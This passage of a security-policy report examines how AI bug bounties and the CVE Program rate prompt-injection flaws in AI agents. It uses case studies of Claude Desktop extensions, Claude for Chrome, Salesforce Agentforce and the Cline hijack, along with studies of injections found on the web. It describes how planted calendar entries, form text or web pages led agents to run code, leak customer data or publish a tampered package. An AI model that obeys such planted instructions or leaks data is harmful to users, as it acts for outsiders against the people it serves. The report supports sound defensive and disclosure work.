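| Inference manipulation, Moderate | $1,000 / $500 / $250 | $1,000 | $100 |

An incomplete report now earns a tenth of what a complete one does. Under the old system, a poor report of a Critical flaw earned more than an excellent report of a Moderate one. The reverse is now true for every type of flaw in the programme. For example, an incomplete report of a Critical code injection pays $3,000, while a complete report of a Moderate one pays $5,000. The size of a bounty is therefore a poor guide to how severe the vendor considered the flaw.

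Microsoft bases its awards on the type of flaw as well as its impact. It classes prompt injection as inference manipulation, for which it pays $4,000 at Important severity. If the injection also runs code, the researcher can argue that it is a code injection, for which Microsoft pays $20,000 at the same severity. When a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest.

Vendors have good reasons to ask for thorough reports. Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It had warned in March about AI-generated reports that described imaginary bugs. In its November 2026 terms, Microsoft threatens to remove people who submit large numbers of reports that no human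 has checked. Vendors can quickly verify that an exploit opens a calculator window, but a long argument about what might follow from it takes more time to check. The pressure to limit bad reports could therefore count against researchers who infer much more than they demonstrate.

### Google, OpenAI and 0DIN

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories, and the most serious covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

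SecurityWeek reports that the top rewards for the best-known products are $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Microsoft rates data theft and privileged actions as equally severe in its AI bug bar.

Google's older rules put more weight on what could happen. Its criteria for AI reports (Google, 2023) excluded wrong model output only where there was no compelling attack scenario or "feasible path" to harm. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Because a feasible path depends on what impact is achievable, a researcher could establish one with a harmless demonstration and a good argument.

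Google asks for more evidence when an exploit runs inside a sandbox. It keeps separate web domains to isolate untrusted content, and under its general rules as of early 2025, running a script there doesn't count as a bug unless the researcher can show that it affects sensitive user data. The same reasoning would suit an agent that runs commands in a sealed environment. The environment is built to allow actions like opening a calculator, so the researcher would have to show a way to escape it or show that it contains sensitive data.

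OpenAI's safety bounty programme accepts problems that don't meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability. For hijacked agents, it requires that an outsider's text reliably trick a victim's agent into "performing a harmful action" or leaking the user's sensitive information. For agent behaviour not on its list, it asks for "plausible and material harm", which leaves more room for argument. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* says each problem must come with clear recommended fixes, because the company won't pay for general suggestions. If prompt injection has no complete fix, a researcher would have to recommend a narrower one, such as an approval step before the agent sends data out.

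OpenAI's requirement that an attack succeed at least half the time excludes some flaws that CVSS would rate High, since unreliability lowers a CVSS score only slightly. The threshold protects OpenAI from flukes only if the attack is tried enough times, and OpenAI didn't set a number of attempts in its announcement. With ten attempts, an attack whose true success rate is 40 percent would meet the threshold more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would miss it about one time in six.

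0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, comes closest to rating the mechanism, because it assigns a severity to each of six kinds of flaw. Extracting a system prompt is Low, although Microsoft doesn't accept it at all. An "interpreter jailbreak", which abuses a model's ability to run code to escape its controlled environment, is Medium. Stealing a model's weights is Severe. Prompt injection, the type of flaw that matters most to agents, ranges from Low to High, and 0DIN's list doesn't give the criteria for choosing a rating within that range.

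| Programme | What counts | What it excludes | Proof required | Is achievable impact enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Theft of another user's data, or privileged actions on their behalf | Injection that affects only the attacker, pretended code execution, content issues | Reliable, minimised proof of concept and an account of the impact | Yes for severity; for payment, the report must "demonstrate" a qualifying impact |
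| Google AI | Changes to a victim's account or data, data theft, several kinds of abuse | Wrong output with no feasible path to harm (2023 criteria) | A clear security impact for the top category | Probably for some categories; less clear for the top one |
| OpenAI safety | Outsider's text that hijacks a victim's agent | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact | Success at least half the time | Mainly for unlisted agent behaviour, if the harm is plausible and material |
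| 0DIN | Six kinds of flaw, including prompt injection | – | – | Severity mostly follows the kind of flaw |

A dash means that 0DIN's severity list doesn't address the point.

### The calculator and the printed word under two rulebooks

Suppose a researcher finds that text on a web page can make an assistant open a calculator on the computer of anyone who asks it to summarize the page. Under Microsoft's AI bug bar, this is Important if running programs counts as a privileged action, because the user has to ask for the summary. If the assistant read the page without anyone asking, it would be Critical. In the Copilot programme, a complete report would earn $20,000 if classed as an Important code injection, or $4,000 if classed as inference manipulation.

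OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents is less favourable. Opening a calculator isn't harmful and leaks no information, so someone applying the rule literally would reject the report even if the attack worked every time. The researcher could instead argue that other commands could plausibly cause harm. OpenAI might also treat the flaw as an ordinary security vulnerability, since its triage teams can move reports between the safety and security programmes. The researcher would probably do best to add a second demonstration in which the agent leaks invented data from a test account.

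Now suppose the web page only makes the assistant print an agreed word. Under Microsoft's criteria, this is a content issue and earns no bounty, because it only influences the output. OpenAI would have no harmful action or leaked information to assess, and the word itself doesn't suggest material harm. Under their rules, both companies would reject the report, which seems right unless the researcher can show that the planted text also reaches a tool.

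The result changes if the printed word comes from somewhere private. If a researcher puts a random word into one test account and gets the assistant to print it in another, the word is evidence that one user can read another's data. The word has no value, but an attacker could reach valuable private data in the same way. Microsoft's AI bug bar rates the extraction of other users' inputs as Important if the data is confidential. A random word also helps to rule out a hallucination, because the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

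### Whether the rules reward more harmful demonstrations

The rules do give researchers some reasons to demonstrate more than opening a calculator. Microsoft says in its general bounty terms that functional exploits are more likely to earn a bounty and that a report without one may earn only part of the award. The researcher then has 90 days to send a working exploit, and Microsoft may pay more for it. Google and OpenAI use examples and definitions that involve harm to a victim.

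But a functional exploit needn't cause damage, and Microsoft's other requirements favour a small payload. Its quality rules for reports before October 2026 asked for a proof of concept with no redundant or irrelevant instructions, and the new rules still require a minimised one. If opening a calculator already proves that commands run, code that then searches the disk for passwords is redundant. Searching the disk would also break Microsoft's testing rules.

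Microsoft's bounty table also gives researchers little reason to demonstrate a more harmful payload once an exploit runs code. An exploit that opens a calculator already demonstrates the best-paid type of flaw. Stealing files wouldn't change the type, and whether the flaw is rated Critical or Important depends largely on the user's involvement. Some incentive to escalate remains, because Microsoft reserves the right to pay more for greater impact.

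The incentive is much stronger for a researcher whose injection only prints a word. That report earns nothing, while a complete report of an injection that leaks another user's data earns at least $4,000 under the bug bar, so the researcher has a strong reason to look for a way to reach private data or a tool. This is mostly good, because a printed word doesn't show whether the injection can reach either one, which is what the vendor most needs to know.

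Whether a demonstration harms anyone depends on where the researcher tests. According to ITPro, OpenAI requires researchers to use their own test accounts as victims and not to put real accounts at risk. Microsoft also asks Copilot researchers to create test accounts and, where possible, to include an agreed string in the account names. With two such accounts and some invented emails, a researcher can demonstrate data theft without touching anyone's data, and they can test the attack in Google's example on their own door.

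These demonstrations produce a realistic result and are harmless because of their setting. They are better evidence than opening a calculator, a payload that is harmless in any setting, because they have to get past the model's refusals and the vendor's checks. They are also closer to a finished attack if the details become public. Microsoft requires researchers to withhold detailed exploit code for 30 days after the fix, which reduces that risk for customers who update promptly.

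Vendors also accept evidence that involves no further exploitation. In its submission instructions, Microsoft asks for a short explanation of how an attacker could exploit another user remotely, and accepts code samples, crash reports, screenshots and video as proof. The Copilot programme also asks for the conversation ID, which presumably helps its engineers see what the model did.

Test accounts don't help when an injection runs a command on the vendor's own server, because the researcher has no test version of that server and must stop at the first proof. Only the vendor can safely find out what else the command could have reached. Under fair rules, the vendor would accept the calculator as sufficient proof and investigate the rest itself, but Microsoft, in its checklist, still expects the researcher to describe the impact in the first submission.

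A researcher who thinks Microsoft judged a report only by its calculator payload can ask for one re-review within 30 days, with a written explanation and any new information. Microsoft's second decision is final. The company therefore sets the rules, applies them and decides appeals for its own products. As a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it may also write the public CVE record.

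## Reports that were declined or left out of the public record

Customers learn how a vendor rated a flaw only if somebody publishes the rating, usually in a CVE record. Some agent flaws never get a CVE record, because the vendor decides that the researcher hasn't found a vulnerability, or fixes the problem on its own servers without announcing it. In 2026 Anthropic turned down reports about Claude's desktop and browser extensions. In the most serious case, it argued that users were responsible for the tools they had installed. It did not turn down the reports because the demonstrations were harmless.

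### When a flaw gets a record

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) shouldn't count something as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, but the programme's examples of impact include an increase in the attacker's access. A flaw that lets an attacker open a calculator on someone else's machine can therefore qualify, even if the demonstration damages nothing.

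A CNA should assign a CVE ID once it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects the flaw to become public, whether or not a fix exists. It should also disclose a flaw that has the potential to cause significant harm, or that requires anyone other than the vendor to act or assess their own risk. The word "potential" suggests that the test is achievable impact, which is also what the CVSS rules score.

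In these rules, "should" means recommended, not mandatory. CNAs decide for themselves how much evidence is enough and which harms are significant. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, the programme recommends assigning a number.

A vendor that is the CNA for its own products makes these judgements first, but others can challenge a refusal. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the number. Researchers whose findings aren't yet public must instead use the dispute process if the vendor finds no vulnerability. MITRE, the non-profit that serves as the programme's secretariat, also acts as a CNA of last resort, typically when a supplier has no CNA or somebody has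 validly disputed a CNA's decision.

Under the CVE programme's rules, other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for a finding that it doesn't.

### Flaws that vendors fix on their own servers

Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw only if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Cloud providers generally didn't disclose flaws they could fix alone. The CVE Program revised its rules in May 2024, and Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) emphasized the word "or" in the new version, which made the potential for significant harm enough even if customers had nothing to do. Microsoft announced that it would publish records for critical cloud flaws on this basis.

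In May 2026 Microsoft published records for three flaws that could leak information from its Copilot assistants, two in Microsoft 365 Copilot and one in Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. In the record for one of them, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company says it has already fully mitigated the flaw and published the record for transparency. A Microsoft employee found the flaw, and nobody had publicly disclosed or exploited it, so outsiders might never have heard of it without the record.

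Microsoft rated this flaw Critical on its own scale and 7.5, or High, under CVSS. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) lists the same two ratings for the other Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, and GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-33111* (2026) lists the Edge flaw as Critical. Both Microsoft 365 flaws have the same CVSS Base answers that NVD gave EchoLeak, but Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3. Microsoft may have considered the newer leaks narrower, but the public descriptions are too short to check this. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-33111* (2026), for example, has one sentence about a command injection that discloses information over a network, so a reader can't tell what the finder demonstrated.

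OpenAI (2025), which is also a CNA, by contrast generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its servers, and its policy covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. Microsoft's CVE-2026-26129, which an employee found in a hosted service, is the kind of flaw that both rules would probably exclude. OpenAI also limits numbers to exploitable, important security issues, and it excludes misconfigurations and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which strengthen a backup layer of protection.

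OpenAI's policy on server flaws may conflict with the CVE rules, which forbid CNAs to base a decision solely on the type of technology and give cloud services and AI as examples. OpenAI could reply that it bases its decision on users having nothing to install. That reason was sufficient under the 2019 rule, but the current rules recommend a CVE ID for a server flaw that could cause significant harm, even if users have nothing to install. The policy doesn't clearly break the rules, because this is only a recommendation and the word "generally" in the policy allows exceptions.

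### Whether a model's behaviour can be a vulnerability

An agent that obeys planted text may have no faulty line of code to fix. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE records should normally cover the software around a model rather than the model. NVIDIA compares most attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes a visitor's commands to it. It adds that every model is vulnerable to some kind of adversarial input, so a record for one model would only repeat what is already known and wouldn't help anyone fix it. The main exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify the affected files and stop using them.

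This is a good argument against a record for the bare fact that a model is open to prompt injection, but it doesn't exclude agents. The CVE definition includes behaviours as well as weaknesses, and a flaw can have a record without a fix. If planted text makes an agent send a customer's email to an outsider, the agent is the affected product and the leak is the impact. The agent's maker can usually address the leak, for example by adding an approval step, even if the model remains just as susceptible to prompt injection.

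Under CVE Program rules, products that become vulnerable by using another product's functions must each get their own CVE number if there is a secure way to use those functions, and must share one number if there isn't. Each badly designed agent would therefore normally get its own record, since a developer can limit what the model can reach. Someone who believes that no restriction makes a model safe to use would have to argue for a single record covering prompt injection in general, which would be of little use to an administrator.

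In October 2025 the CVE programme's AI Working Group presented the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, with a draft playbook on when problems such as prompt injection should get CVE numbers. The group said most issues arise in applications, not models. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, the group's early view was that an injection that merely gets past a detector generally shouldn't qualify, while one that exposes personal data or causes another familiar security weakness can. The current CVE rules, in force since 25 August 2026, similarly recommend against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability, unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw.

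The distinction is sensible, but a harmless payload could cause a flaw to be misclassified. An injection that only prints a word looks like a bypassed filter, even if the same text could make the agent leak a customer's records.

A CVE Program forum on AI in July 2026 didn't settle these questions. It discussed the large number of flaws that AI tools find in other software, and there was no clear consensus on how far to change the programme (CVE Program, 2026).

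### Claude Desktop extensions

Claude Desktop extensions are add-ons that connect Anthropic's assistant to other services and to the user's computer. In February 2026 LayerX, which sells browser security, reported that an entry in a user's Google Calendar could make Claude run code on the user's computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a demonstration in which the user asks Claude to deal with recent calendar events. Claude reads the planted entry, passes its instructions to another extension that can run commands, and downloads and runs code from the researcher's own collection. LayerX reported no damage from the demonstration.

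LayerX gave the flaw a score of 10.0. Its report has no vector string, but under CVSS version 3 a flaw can score 10.0 only if User Interaction is None and Scope is Changed. Both values are doubtful. The user has to ask Claude to handle the calendar, and the extensions run without a sandbox, which makes them resemble the PDF reader in FIRST's example, where Scope is Unchanged. Changing those two values lowers the score to 8.8. That is still High, so an inflated score can't explain Anthropic's refusal.

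Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the product as a local development tool whose users configure the add-ons, choose to run them and decide on their permissions. A spokesperson added that a victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". The company advised users to be as careful with these add-ons as with any other third-party software.

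Anthropic has a reasonable case. Programs that run commands are useful because they run commands, and any program a person installs can misuse that person's permissions. The current CVE rules also support it to some extent. They recommend against treating a well-documented change from the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it. (The CVE Program expanded its guidance on default settings in August, six months after the dispute.)

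But a user can choose two tools without choosing to connect them. They might reasonably want Claude to read a calendar and, at other times, to run code, without wanting strangers who send calendar invitations to decide what code it runs. Claude connected the tools by itself. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs code unless the user has agreed to it at least once, which seems a modest request. The extensions also come from Anthropic's own marketplace and install with one click, so some users may not think of them as development tools.

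Fixing this might have a drawback, as LayerX concedes. A stricter barrier between tools would limit what Claude can do unattended, which is much of the product's appeal. Anthropic could make the barrier the default and let users who want that freedom switch it off.

Anthropic had already decided not to fix the flaw in DXT when LayerX published its findings. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic didn't dispute the facts, and the debate was about whether vendors or their customers should make such products safe. Roy Paz of LayerX called for a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who has to secure each layer.

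### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is already signed in. On 27 April 2026, LayerX reported a flaw in it, later named ClaudeBleed. The flaw let another browser extension pose as the user and give Claude instructions. According to CyberScoop, LayerX said Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated one it was already handling. Anthropic added new approval steps on 6 May, but LayerX could still take over the agent in some situations.

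Anthropic had also stopped other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary text, and allowed them to start only nine fixed tasks. On 21 May the security firm Manifold reported that Claude would start these tasks in response to a click generated by a script. Some of the tasks read the user's email, latest document and calendar. Manifold demonstrated that Claude accepted the false click. The Hacker News (2026) later confirmed from the code that the extension did not check whether clicks were genuine.

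Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, though an attacker can only trigger a prompt that Anthropic wrote. It rated the flaw 7.7 in the default mode, where Claude asks before it reads anything, and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists the attack as one of four on agents that different teams published over about ten days in July.

Manifold also reported that the extension could open in a mode that skips all permission checks if its internal address contained a certain setting. Only the extension can create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit this one.

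Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both. It closed the false-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the permission report as informative, since the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

The answer on permissions is fair, because nobody has shown that an outsider can reach the setting, so the flaw currently gives an attacker no new access. Manifold's proposed change, always starting in the mode that asks first, would still be a worthwhile precaution.

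The other answer was fair when Anthropic gave it. The CVE rules let a CNA treat what remains after an incomplete fix either as a new vulnerability or as part of the old one, and vendors need some way to merge duplicates. But Anthropic marked the older report as resolved before 9 June, and Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in the version of 7 July. A researcher whose report had been merged into the resolved one had no open report to follow. It was also unclear whether Anthropic still planned a fix or had accepted the remaining risk.

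By 14 July, The Hacker News had found no patch, CVE number or advisory for either of Manifold's findings, and Anthropic hadn't responded publicly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes ClaudeBleed as closed, but that doesn't show that Anthropic fixed the false click.

Anthropic's products do get CVE records. Expel, a security vendor, tracks 50 connected with Claude, and two of the three it ranks highest were fixed in specific versions of Claude Code. The Claude for Chrome extension runs in the customer's browser and has version numbers, so it isn't a purely hosted service either. The lack of a CVE record for these reports therefore looks more like a decision about them than a general policy.

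### Salesforce Agentforce

The Agentforce flaws of September 2026 differ from the other cases because the vendor, Salesforce, accepted the report and fixed the problem. Agentforce is Salesforce's system of agents that work with a company's customer records. Zenity, an AI agent security company, found that an outsider could hide instructions in a public enquiry form. When an agent later processed the enquiry, it followed the instructions and sent company names and deal sizes to the outsider. Zenity named the attack chain SalesBleed.

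Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity told Salesforce about the vulnerabilities in June and that Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August, more than a month before Zenity published. The article quotes no statement from Salesforce and mentions no severity score or CVE number, though a record of either may exist.

Zenity's payload requested two kinds of data, but the researchers noted that it "could have asked for anything" within reach of the agent's search tool, typically including accounts and contacts. A rating based on achievable impact would therefore cover much of a company's customer database, rather than only the few business figures taken in the demonstration.

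Salesforce repaired the control that the attack had evaded, which removes untrusted links from an agent's output. This stopped the attack from sending data out, but it didn't necessarily stop the agent from following instructions in a customer record. A CVE record could accurately describe the flaw as a failure to remove links without mentioning prompt injection, and a reader would then have little reason to connect it with agents.

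Customers had nothing to install, but a company with a public enquiry form might still want to check whether anyone had used the flaw before August. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when others need to assess their risk, even if they don't need to act, so a case like this could qualify without a claim of significant harm.

### Reasons for refusing a report

Vendors can decline a report because they think the harm is small or because they think someone else should prevent it. The table sorts the reasons that appear in these cases and policies.

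| Reason | Example | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No harm shown or possible | Anthropic on the permission setting, which outsiders can't reach | Severity |
| The user approves the action | Claude for Chrome's approval box, which lowers Manifold's score | Severity |
| The user chose the configuration | Anthropic on Claude Desktop extensions | Responsibility |
| A known limit of models | OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks and other model behaviour | Responsibility |
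| An earlier report covers it | Anthropic on the false click | Neither |

None of these reports were declined because the payload was harmless. A vendor could still give that reason under bounty rules that require a harmful action. The reason is weak if the demonstration establishes new access, and much stronger if it doesn't, as with the permission setting.

An approval box reduces severity because an attentive user can stop the attack. A vendor that treats a click as consent to everything that follows is arguing about responsibility rather than severity. That would be unfair to a user who doesn't know where the request came from, and in the false-click attack the user never started the task.

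Choosing a risky configuration doesn't make the resulting harm any smaller. FIRST advises analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration when that is reasonable, so an analyst could score an attack as Critical while a CNA declines to record it, and both could be following their rules. A researcher who responds to such a refusal by arguing for a higher score doesn't address the vendor's reason for refusing.

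The known limits of models don't reduce the harm either. NVIDIA argues that responsibility lies with the application rather than the model, which makes sense if one company trains the model and another builds the agent. This is a weaker defense for Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI when they do both.

Both sides in these disputes have something to gain. LayerX, Manifold and Zenity are security companies, so a frightening report about an AI agent is good publicity for them, and terms like "zero-click" and a score of 10.0 make it more frightening. A vendor that declines a report avoids engineering work and an embarrassing public record, and can keep a feature that customers like. The best protection against both biases is evidence that outsiders can check, such as the extension's code, which The Hacker News inspected. A published vector string would also have let readers see which of LayerX's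 assumptions they disagreed with.

It is unclear whether LayerX or Manifold tried to get around Anthropic's decisions through the CVE Program. Their flaws were public, so they could have asked for a CVE number under the 72-hour rule if Anthropic or the responsible CNA refused.

### What a missing record costs customers

If a flaw has no CVE number, customers have no common name for it and don't get the assessments that others attach to CVE records, such as CISA's and the EPSS estimate. A company that uses a list of CVE numbers to decide what to fix won't see the flaw.

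Basic facts, such as which version fixes a flaw, can also be hard to confirm. In March 2026, researchers disclosed ShadowPrompt, a flaw that let any website give instructions to Claude for Chrome. The researchers said version 1.0.41 fixed it, but VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* found no release note from Anthropic confirming this, so users had to rely on the researchers' account. A CVE record should identify the fixed version.

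Other public lists only partly fill the gap. The OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated summary describes the flaw as critical and notes that Anthropic declined to fix it. This helps people who study AI risks, but administrators need to know which extensions and settings are affected.

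Scanners can miss a flaw even when it has a public record. Expel found that they covered only 44 percent of the Claude-related CVEs it was tracking. Records for agent flaws are also hard to find by type. Microsoft filed the Edge flaw under command injection, an older category that covers many flaws unrelated to AI. In March, Microsoft used the phrase "AI command injection" for a similar flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). The standard catalogue of weakness types has an entry for prompt injection, but according to the entry's guidance, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, another entry may fit better when an agent trusts third-party text, as can happen in indirect injection.

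Publishing everything would also have drawbacks. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws they can't act on, and it added a filter to hide them. The CVE Program requires a tag on records that concern only hosted services, which serves a similar purpose. Since customers can easily filter out records, an unwanted record is a smaller problem for them than a missing one.

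A CNA can also mark a CVE record as disputed and explain why, so a vendor's objection needn't keep a flaw out of the catalogue. For Claude Desktop extensions, such a record could have described the attack, listed the permissions it needs and given Anthropic's reasons for leaving the product unchanged. Customers could then have decided whether to accept the risk. In the October 2025 discussion, CVE Board members recognised that permanently disputed records remain a problem, though some thought it more useful to present both views than to have a panel choose between them.

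Missing records also distort comparisons between vendors. Microsoft published three Copilot flaws in May 2026, at least one of which its own employee had found. A buyer who counts CVE records would think a vendor that silently fixed three similar flaws had a safer product, and so would penalise Microsoft for publishing. Studies of AI flaws that rely on the CVE list have the same bias, including *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), which covers 2021 to 2025.

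## Whether harmless demonstrations are followed by harmful attacks

Assessors who rate a calculator exploit High assume that somebody could use the same flaw to do real harm. There is little evidence so far that attackers have done this with AI agents. Public websites contain thousands of planted instructions, but most are pranks or attempts to control how AI systems use the site. In two well-known break-ins at makers of coding agents, the payload did almost no damage. The flaws still weren't minor, because in both cases the intruder could probably have chosen a much worse payload.

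### Planted instructions on public websites

Three teams have looked for prompt injections on real websites. Google searched several monthly archives from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of one monthly archive and added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected servers. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases that the company detected.

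| Study | Sample | Method of sorting pranks from attacks | Main result | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Archives of 2–3 billion pages each | Keyword search, then classification by Google's Gemini model, then human review | 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 | Not tested |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus 3,346 server records | Keyword search, then human review and grouping by purpose | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Up to 8 percent in laboratory tests |
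| Unit 42 | The company's own detections | The harm that the text was meant to cause | Twelve cases, eight of them High or Critical | No confirmed success for the scam it describes in most detail |

The injections were rare in the Common Crawl part of Khodayari and colleagues' sample, appearing on about one page in 124,000 and on only 285 sites. In the full set of injections, 54 templates account for 95 percent, and the most common is an instruction to the model to return random numbers. Roughly 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted four-fifths of the injections, and less than 2 percent came from comments and other user posts.

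Google found a similar mixture of pranks, search-ranking tricks and requests to keep AI agents away. A few injections tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the user's files, though Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed. It also found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones that reused the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. Attackers had been able to read the published methods for months, but hardly any had used them on the public web. This is the most direct evidence on whether attackers copy demonstrations.

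Google reported a 32 percent rise in malicious injections but gave no counts, which makes the rise harder to interpret. It could be an increase from 100 to 132, or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because agents are now more useful targets and partly because attackers are automating their work.

Unit 42 is more alarmed than Google and describes the technique as "actively weaponized". Google looked at similar text and mostly saw individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. Much of the difference arises because Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, since defenders can rarely see which injections work. Of its twelve cases, three are Critical, five High, two Medium and two Low. One Critical case is a hidden instruction on a website for an agent to delete its database.

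Intent is a sensible way to sort a collection of attempts, but it would be a poor way to rate the severity of a flaw. If ratings were based on intent, an exploit that gave control of a machine would be Low when a researcher who meant no harm used it only to open a calculator, and a crude instruction to delete a database would be Critical even if no agent ever obeyed it.

Only Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey the injections. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the format preserved the page's structure, which helps a model recognise that the injected text is in a hidden comment or a label. These rates are far below the 50 percent that OpenAI's bounty programme requires, but 1 percent might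 be enough for an attacker whose page attracts thousands of agents. The trials tested only summarising, so they can't show how often an agent with tools would carry out a harmful action.

Unit 42's most detailed case is a scam advertisement, found in December 2025, whose page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The page's maker intended harm, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad-review system.

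Later reports describe more attempts that look criminal. In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covered ten injections found by the security company Forcepoint, whose aims included fraud and stealing access keys. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said the impact depends on the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns found by another security company, Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had pushed their sites up the search results to make agents more likely to find them, which takes more effort than hiding a joke in a web page.

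### A stolen key and an unwanted agent

The Cline case shows that an attacker can quickly copy a harmless demonstration. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, set up a Claude-based agent to read and sort problem reports posted on the project's GitHub page. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, disclosed that the agent had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack it by planting text in a report. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could then steal the credentials used to publish Cline.

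In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructed the events from public GitHub records. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without an answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes later.

By then, someone else had already used Khan's method against the real Cline project. Khan had tested it on his own publicly visible copy of the project, where it could harm nobody. Bargury concluded with high confidence that an unknown person found the tests there and carried out the attack on 28 January, 26 days after Khan ran them. Cline's fix blocked the method but didn't cancel the stolen credentials, and on 17 February someone used them to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool.

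The tampered version installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Nothing else in the package had changed. The tampered version was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, recorded roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Assessors gave this release very different ratings:

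| Assessor | Assessment | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-reviewed advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) | Low | OpenClaw is legitimate software, though nobody had agreed to install it |
| Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* | Low impact, more like a prank than a serious attack | The package is benign and its background service doesn't start |
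| StepSecurity | A persistent backdoor | The background service survives a restart and the removal of Cline |
| Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) | Critical, with Exploit Maturity set to Attacked | An unauthorised person published the package |
| Bargury | "As high as it gets" | An outsider gained control of Cline's releases |

Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, and StepSecurity disagree about whether the tampered package installs OpenClaw's background service, which anyone with a spare computer could check. If it does, the Low rating understates the severity even of what happened, because a permanently running agent is a new way into the machine. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry imported from a public list of harmful packages, classifies the release as malicious code but gives no severity.

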